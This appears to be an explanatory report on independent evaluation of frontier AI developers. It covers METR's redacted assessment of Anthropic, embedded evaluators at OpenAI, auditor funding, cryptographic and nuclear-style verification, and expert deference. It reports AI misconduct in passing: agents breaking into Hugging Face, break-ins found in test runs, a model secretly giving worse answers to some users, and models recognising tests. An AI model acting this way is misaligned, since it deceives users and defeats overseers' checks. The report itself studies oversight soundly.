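The scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval is wide, since a year's worth of earlier progress would take eight months at 1.5 and a little over four at 2.8.

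The interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is a judgement that draws on evidence beyond the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons why the real speed-up could be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may have improved most, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may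 have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging tool, saying that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, if nine tenths of a project consists of waiting for a training run, doing the other tenth 12 times as fast saves only about 9% of the total time.

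Private access also raised METR's main result above the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR was able to include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Outsiders who worked only from released models would have been several months behind.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, who defended the redactions for Anthropic, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In the full statement printed by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the evidence would have worsened the risks METR worries about, and said METR had "complete independence"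 to reach its own conclusions.

METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reported. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates, according to KSL. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts, who never saw it, might have read it differently.

It would be unfair to judge Anthropic's October terms by this episode. McCandlish wrote that the assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. METR was still finishing the assessment when Anthropic announced the programme on 15 October, so the two are easy to confuse. Under the programme, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, whereas in the assessment it could remove anything non-public. Whether METR can publish more under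 the new terms will depend on what those categories cover. If they include training methods, for instance, Anthropic could still remove much of the same evidence.

### The right to report what was withheld

METR couldn't publish the redacted evidence, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo has negotiated similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency", at OpenAI. Transluce will report which additional access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

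These rights let readers know when a company has removed something from a report. Without a note about the redaction, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing, never looked, or found something that the company removed. Such notes can also make a company hesitate to redact, because journalists write about them. Several news outlets reported that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and the company had to defend its decision in public.

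But the note can't replace the evidence. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Six suggest it is, four suggest it isn't, and the evaluator concludes that it probably is. The company redacts five of the six. Readers now see one piece of evidence for danger, four against, a conclusion that the model is probably dangerous, and a note that five pieces are missing. They can go by the evidence they see or trust the evaluator's conclusion. If they trust the evaluator, they can't catch an honest mistake in how the evaluator weighed the missing pieces.

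Some notes are also hard to write. METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. If every report carries a vague note that the company removed something important, readers will learn to ignore the notes. A specific note is more useful, such as one stating that a redaction concerned the cause of a speed-up and not its size.

The evaluator also has to decide which redactions are important enough to mention. In its report on four companies, METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called this "a subjective judgment call". A second evaluator with the same access could help check such judgments.

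Another option is to show the full report to someone other than the public. The complete version of Transluce's findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can then ask the company difficult questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator would be more useful to the affected public than a board, because it doesn't answer to the company. Cryptographic methods might eventually let outsiders confirm some results without seeing the confidential information behind them.

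### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a company has a reason to judge it leniently. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 5% to 30%. The harsh report then costs the auditor an expected $1.25 million in the next year alone. An honest auditor may write it anyway, but the public can't tell which auditors are honest.

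METR avoids this by taking no payment for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Companies do give it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. METR used most of the tokens from Anthropic's assessment to analyse the data, so they served more as a resource for the work than as a fee. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either.

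An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR couldn't have studied Anthropic's unreleased models without permission, and losing that permission would have ended the work, just as losing a contract would. So METR's admission that working relationships influenced its report on four companies matters more than whether anyone paid for the report.

It is somewhat reassuring that METR's public criticism of Anthropic hasn't ended their relationship. In May, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, among other problems. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time about whether its July models might have crossed a warning threshold.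 But Anthropic's chief executive has argued for outside scrutiny, so a company that dislikes scrutiny might react differently.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If its evaluators found a serious danger in a leading model, some of its clients might postpone their projects, which gives Accenture a stake in the results. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI will improve the testing. That may well be true, but the knowledge comes from this same client work.

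An evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Anthropic's standard. Accenture might meet this standard while depending on the success of AI in general. A stricter rule would make evaluators disclose all their business with AI developers, so that readers could judge their independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

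They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One way would be pooled funding, where each developer pays a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent body assigns evaluators and pays them from it. A developer that disliked a report would have to pay the same fee the next year. The fund would still need a rule that gave evaluators access, and it would be vulnerable if developers lobbied together for lower fees or gentler evaluators.

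Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The board gets most of its money from compulsory fees on those companies and on brokers. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so copying this model would not by itself stop AI developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

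AI companies also choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts, according to NDTV. A developer could pick the organisation it expects to be most lenient, and the public would see only a respectable name. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly picked organisations with a reputation to protect. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's four choices good, although he thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but a company that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

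Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but even there the developer will hire the auditor.

OpenAI's approval of individual staff raises a similar problem. Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before anyone gets access to an unreleased model, but a company could also use a vague security concern to keep out an evaluator who has made embarrassing discoveries before, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. This would be harder to hide if companies published how many people they had rejected and the general reasons.

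Critics of OpenAI's pilots have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would probably not want the company involved, especially after the autumn dismissals. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

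Slack matters because it contains what employees tell each other when no assessor is present. Old messages can reveal problems that an evaluator wouldn't know to ask about in an interview. In July, for instance, an outsider with access to Slack might have found the internal team's observations from May before the incident leaders did, if anyone had discussed them there.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

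OpenAI has given outsiders private material that few had seen before, and a cautious first pilot is reasonable when a leak could do damage. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. That is less than Altman promised in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. It should soon be clearer whether OpenAI is working up to the promise or has dropped it.

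The limits could also affect the results. Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding about whether OpenAI's models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that the company has agreed not to hide data merely for being unfavourable. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion, readers will need to know how much of the relevant evidence it saw, because that result would be fairly reassuring if it covered 90% of the records but not if it covered only a tenth of them, chosen by OpenAI.

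## Verifying claims without revealing secrets

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence in November because it might have helped competitors, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. It would be better if a developer could prove a particular fact, such as which model it tested, without revealing the secrets behind it. Governments first worked on this problem for nuclear weapons, where the secret is how to build a bomb.

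### The UK-Norway Initiative

Suppose Britain promises to dismantle a warhead and Norway wants to check that it does. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make any, so Norwegian inspectors can't look inside the warhead. But if they see only a closed container, they can't tell whether it holds a warhead at all.

The two countries began working on this in 2007 as the UK-Norway Initiative. In 2009 they rehearsed a dismantlement in Norway, with Norwegians playing a fictional nuclear power and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A source of radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. In 2010 they held a second exercise at a British site, with Norwegians as the inspectors.

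They also built an information barrier together. A detector measures the gamma rays from the closed container. The full measurement would reveal too much about the weapon, so the electronics hide it and check it against an agreed standard, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or red light.

Neither side could trust a box the other had built. A British box might have a hidden switch that turned the light green on command, while a Norwegian box might secretly store the measurement. The inspectors also couldn't take the box home afterwards to examine it, because it might contain British secrets.

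Their answer was to design the box jointly from simple parts and make several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take others away to dismantle. If there are ten and the inspectors dismantle the nine they don't use, a host who rigs one has a 90% chance of being caught.

The exercises showed that inspectors could use seals, cameras and radiation checks to follow a container through dismantlement without learning the hosts' secrets. But the inspectors couldn't be sure that the object they started with was a real warhead, because a lump of the right plutonium in a tin would also turn the light green. The barrier remained a prototype, and no disarmament treaty has used it.

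### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Computer scientists invented the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a physical version in *A Zero-knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their test compares a warhead awaiting dismantlement with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. With invented numbers, it works like this:

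1. The host prepares two sets of neutron detectors in secret. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics.
2. The host "preloads" each detector with the negative of the expected image. Where a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through, the host preloads 700. Where it would let 550 through, the host preloads 450.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead.
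4. The host fires the same number of neutrons at both warheads.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match and the host was honest, every detector shows about 1,000.

The inspector would see the same flat count of 1,000 for any warhead design, and so would learn nothing about this one. The inspector would learn nothing from the random scatter either, because counts vary by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000) however much of the total came from the preload.

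A fake that let 400 neutrons through instead of 300 would produce a count of about 1,100. The host could try to hide this by preloading only 600 in the set meant for the fake. But if the inspector put that set behind the reference warhead, it would show 900. The host has to guess where each set will go, and guesses wrong half the time. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

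The test still depends on the reference warhead being genuine, so the problem from the UK-Norway exercises remains, but only for a single warhead. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tried the method in a laboratory on stacks of metal cubes, a much easier test than a real warhead would be.

### Test questions the company can't see

In an AI evaluation, the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, because a model that has trained on them will score too well. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to store them.

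In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried to protect both secrets with a test in which the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched in January.

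The test ran in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the running code. Google and AVERI each submitted code and approved the other's before the encrypted weights and questions entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and it graded them itself.

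Enclaves normally protect one customer from the company that owns the computer. Here they had to protect two users of the same computer from each other, and each user's code could have been written to leak the other's secrets. Reading all the code would show whether it could leak anything, but Google's code contains trade secrets too. According to MINT Research, Google can black out the secret parts, as long as software confirms that those parts call only approved functions with no route to the network. AVERI can then approve code it hasn't read, because that code can't send the questions out.

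The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was too complicated to inspect or restrict in time, and AVERI accepted it anyway. Google also owned the computers, and its own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI was therefore in roughly the position of a Norwegian inspector using a British-made box, although outsiders had validated part of how Google built the system.

According to the technical report, computing in an enclave adds less than 5% overhead, based on measurements by the chip maker Nvidia, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fits on one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the researchers haven't yet done this with encrypted groups of machines. Still, the pilot was a large step from the 2024 rehearsal described in OpenMined's *PySyft used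 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which used public questions and GPT-2, a public model from 2019. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes another earlier prototype for running safety tests in enclaves.

The public learned that the method works but not how Gemini did, because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence.

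### Proving which model answered

Even a perfect enclave can't show that customers get the model that the evaluator tested. A company could have one model tested and then serve a cheaper or less safe one. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed attaching cryptographic proofs to test results, so that users wouldn't have to take a developer's scores on trust. The difficulty was keeping the computation manageable for large models.

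Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produces a given reply, on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a "commitment", a fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. After the model replies, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. Anyone with the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof can then check the proof without seeing the weights.

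A short proof can cover billions of calculations because two different polynomials of degree at most *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. The provider encodes the whole calculation as polynomials, and the checker tests these polynomials at random points. If a polynomial has degree one million and the checker picks from 2¹²⁴ points, a false one has less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing. Random masking keeps the values at those points from revealing the model's weights.

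Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Preparing the fingerprint takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally. Still, FlashProve can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove that many with the same model.

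By default, a valid proof checks only one token of the reply, although Anthropic also tested checking all of them. It doesn't cover the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers also have to get the fingerprint from someone they trust. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could supply the fingerprint of its cheap model and truthfully prove that the cheap model answered.

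The largest gap is between the model that FlashProve proves and the one that companies run. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how the chips group the work. FlashProve needs exact results, so it proves a copy of the model converted to whole numbers. None of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the copy's first choice at every token. Anthropic's measurements on one set of texts suggest why. The copy's first choice differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions, so if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in a thousand tries. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number copy or accept a looser check that makes cheating easier.

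Two rival systems published the same month make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also uses a whole-number copy but proves the entire reply, including the random choices. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so *Sable* suits only models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead spot-checks the floating-point calculation, because Song objects that a whole-number copy "is not what runs."

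| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Whole-number copy | Whole-number copy | Random parts of the real calculation |
| Covers random word choice | No | Yes | Yes, within a tolerance |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion with full sampling |
| Cost of proving | 72–94 times normal processing | 41–50 times | 450 seconds of chip time for one proof |
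| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111–500 MB | 8 MB |

All three are research systems. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in Claude, and it warns that the paper, the machine-checked mathematics and the working code may not match exactly.

Customers have some reason to want such proofs. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude Fable would deliberately give worse answers, without telling the user, if a filter detected that someone was using it to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should therefore guarantee how a model behaves when it answers, as well as how they trained it. A proof would expose a switch to a weaker model, but if the company hid an instruction in the prompt, the proof would help only if it also covered hidden prompts. Covering them is one of Song's aims.

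Anthropic also suggests that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). For example, a regulator could require companies to serve only approved models and ask them for proofs.

### How many records to check

Few companies would pay 72 times the normal cost for every reply. If a provider had to prove only one reply in a thousand, the extra cost would fall to about 7%. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the cost of each proof in a similar way, by opening only a few randomly chosen steps of the calculation. One such check gives less certainty than a full proof, but a provider that keeps cheating will probably get caught.

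Suppose that 1% of a company's records break a rule, and an inspector checks 300 at random. The probability that all 300 are fine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector finds at least one breach about 95% of the time. Checking 300 records works about as well when the company has a million records as when it has ten thousand.

Rare breaches are much harder to find. If 0.1% of records show a breach, an inspector who checks 300 has only a 26% chance of finding one, and would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Anthropic initially found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. An inspector who read 300 of those runs at random would have had a 0.6% chance of finding any of the three, and would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. Random checks are useful for learning whether a company routinely breaks a rule, but they are a poor way to find a single attack on somebody else's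 servers.

The calculation also assumes that the records are complete. Say a company has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 break the rule, and it deletes 900 of those before the inspector arrives. The chance of finding a breach drops from 95% to 26%. If it deletes all 1,000, no amount of checking will find one. A company can fingerprint its records as it creates them, which stops it from changing them later, but fingerprinting can't reveal activity that the company never recorded.

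The inspector must also choose the sample after the company has fixed its records, and the company must not be able to have the sample redrawn. Song's system has no inspector. A formula picks the sample from the provider's own data, so a cheating provider could make small changes and try again until the formula picked only honest parts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is why the system needs 315 samples even to catch a provider that fakes half of the work. Catching one that fakes a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

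### Accounting for chips

A proof about a reply doesn't show what the company's other chips are doing. Song's proofs don't establish which chip did the work, only that the provider has a valid record of it. An agreement to slow down AI development would need a way to check that nobody was training a forbidden model elsewhere.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' claims about their training runs. Each chip would periodically store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and developers would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, match them to the declared runs, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the records were real. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest an undeclared one.

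Large training runs are easier to catch this way because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, inspectors who sampled 300 chips would have the same 95% chance of finding one of them, provided that the chip had stored a fingerprint during the run. Shavit's scheme assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that owners can't tamper with the fingerprints. Inspectors who repeat the training would also have to allow for small differences caused by floating-point rounding, and a cheat might exploit that allowance. Shavit proposed the scheme but didn't test it in a working data centre.

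*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of safeguards, meant to avoid depending on any one of them. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The separate devices matter because a country may distrust security features in chips that a rival designed.

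If six layers of verification each caught a violation 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would catch it 95% of the time. But the layers may not be independent. Chip features and monitoring devices are useless in an undeclared data centre, where inspectors would depend on other evidence, such as a report from an employee. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so their cost is uncertain. Governments would also have to agree to let inspectors in.

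### What a proof can't show

A disarmament inspector mostly needs to know what an object is. If it is a warhead and the host takes it apart, the host has kept its promise. With an AI model, people also need to know how it will behave.

If OpenAI had attached a valid proof to everything its agents did in July, Hugging Face could have confirmed that a particular research model, with particular weights, produced each step of the break-in. The proofs would not have prevented the break-in.

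Proving a safety test result has the same limit. A company could prove that the model it serves scored 98% on hidden questions, but the score would mean little if the questions were easy or the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Someone still has to judge whether the test was good and whether 98% is enough.

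## When a lay public should defer to experts

Most people can't judge whether a safety test was any good, so they have to rely on experts. But if a model scores 98%, the people who would suffer from the other 2% have some claim to help decide whether that is enough to release it.

Philosophers distinguish between being *an authority* and being *in authority*. A structural engineer is an authority on whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, while the council that owns the bridge is in authority over whether to close it. If the engineer calls the bridge unsafe, the council has good reason to believe the engineer, but the decision to close it still belongs to the council. An AI developer with large computing resources usually has both kinds of authority over its models, since it knows the most about them and decides whether to release them.

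Experts have authority on the facts of their subject, which gives other people a reason to believe what they say about it even without being able to follow the reasoning. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may be wrong on the main questions. Well-informed people flatly disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so some of them must be wrong and can be experts on that question only in the weaker sense.

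### The argument for deference

1. Every safety decision depends partly on facts, such as how often a model breaks out of its sandbox.
2. Experts are more likely than lay people to be right about these facts.
3. Lay people can tell who the experts are.
4. The experts honestly report what they believe, and their interests haven't distorted it.
5. People who want to be right should rely on whoever is more likely to be right, if they can identify that person and expect an honest answer.
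6. So the public should defer to experts on the facts.

This argument doesn't show that experts should make the decision. That would need another premise, that the facts alone settle what to do.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have little advantage. He cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. If this holds for AI, it probably matters most for forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2035. It is less plausible for reading transcripts, because a trained evaluator can recognise that an agent used a stolen password and most people can't. The public therefore has more reason to defer on narrow questions about what a model did than on broad ones about where AI is heading.

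### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a lay person could choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a lay person's trust in an expert is always blind, because the lay person lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a lay person can have good grounds for thinking one expert has better reasons than the other, even without sharing those reasons. These grounds can come from the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and from the agreement of other experts.

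A novice often can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. The public gets only part of the argument about AI risk. Anyone could follow METR's complaint in May that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, but readers of METR's redacted November assessment had to rely on METR's judgement.

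Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than their number suggests when some of them repeat what others say. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and an expert calls it dangerous 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. If one such expert calls it dangerous, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 80%. If a second expert, working independently, agrees, the probability rises to 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, it stays at 80%. Goldman shows that even a follower who repeats the first expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence, if that 40% is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

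Goldman gives the example of a rumour, which is no more believable after four people repeat it than after one if all four got it from the same source. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an encryption method used across the internet. An app developer posted it, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it "from a few people", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Readers could not tell whether those people had separate sources.

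Experts on AI risk often share sources too. METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR was working from Anthropic's data. METR's agreement is still some evidence that the risk was low, because METR looks for mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning and has publicly criticised some. It does much less to address the worry that Anthropic's records were incomplete.

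Credentials reflect a kind of agreement among established experts, who award them. Doctors need a licence, but AI safety evaluators don't. A doctorate in machine learning is better evidence that someone can train a model than that they can estimate its dangers. Credentials can also lend weight to hearsay. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in November that he had heard "many, many rumors" of a discovery that would break RSA, but that he didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out. He was also "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography, and he was right about that. His credentials were good evidence that he understood the subject, but they weren't good evidence that his sources understood it.

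Interests are easier for outsiders to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The public can usually find out who employs an AI expert, though not always who owns shares or hopes for a job. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. For example, AI safety researchers might overstate dangers because donors fund work on dangers, and comparing the researchers with each other wouldn't reveal this bias.

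Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Novices can therefore check for themselves whether an expert's predictions keep proving right. Nobody can build such a record on AI catastrophes, but experts can build one on smaller events. In May METR reported that AI agents could plausibly start running in secret on a small scale, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had started those agents, so this isn't quite what METR described, and METR had said only that it was plausible. METR's record is still better than that of anyone who had ruled such things out.

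### Facts and values in a safety judgement

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times, sees no break-outs and is fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a hundred. That is probably enough evidence to call the model safe if a break-out would waste an engineer's afternoon, but the evaluator should want far more if it could shut down a hospital. An evaluator who calls a model "safe", or a company that calls a risk "low", has therefore already judged how much the possible harm matters, though they may not have noticed doing so.

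Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting the number of runs and break-outs and letting others decide how many are too many. But they also choose what to measure. An evaluator who tests for hacking but not for effects on lonely teenagers has judged which harms matter. The public, or someone acting for it, would need a say in choosing the tests as well as setting the pass mark.

Medicine has had the same argument. Martin Delaney, later a prominent AIDS activist in San Francisco, once took part in a trial of a drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The trial stopped because of the side effects. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Delaney thought he had got a fair deal, and he wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth running. He was disputing who should make that judgment, not what the drug did to nerves.

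### Experts who depend on AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for a developer, and others, sometimes including university researchers, need a developer's permission to study its best models. In November the cryptographer Chris Peikert called on AI companies to give academics access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks on encryption as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

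Goldman advises preferring the expert without a conflict of interest, but there may not be one. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to do when every available expert may have interests that differ from ours, and suspects this is usually the case. The obvious remedy is to make experts declare their interests so that readers can allow for them.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure of conflicts of interest using jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer their estimate was to its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser had this conflict, the estimator knew how the adviser was paid.

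| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| An accurate estimate | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they went about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimates still went up. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel exaggerating is morally acceptable once the estimators have been warned, and that they may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

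*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments on both explanations. Sunita Sah directly replicated that work in 2019 and also found little or no sign that disclosure changed what recipients did. Their estimates were neither higher nor less accurate, and they didn't discount the advice more. It is therefore doubtful that disclosure leaves people much worse off, or that they correct for a bias once they know about it.

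Reputation might restrain advisers outside a one-off experiment. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers compete for clients in a later coin-jar experiment, and concluded that such competition may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, where the public rarely gets to choose the evaluator. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, also distrust the experiments more favourable to disclosure, because disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. An AI researcher with shares in their employer is more likely to be sincere but slightly too optimistic, and readers can't easily tell how much to discount the researcher's claims.

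Removing a conflict of interest is better than disclosing it. METR refuses payment, which removes a financial conflict but not one arising from access. Disclosure may help more when experts can avoid conflicts, because their advice is more persuasive when they have none to declare.

### Anthropic's cryptography results

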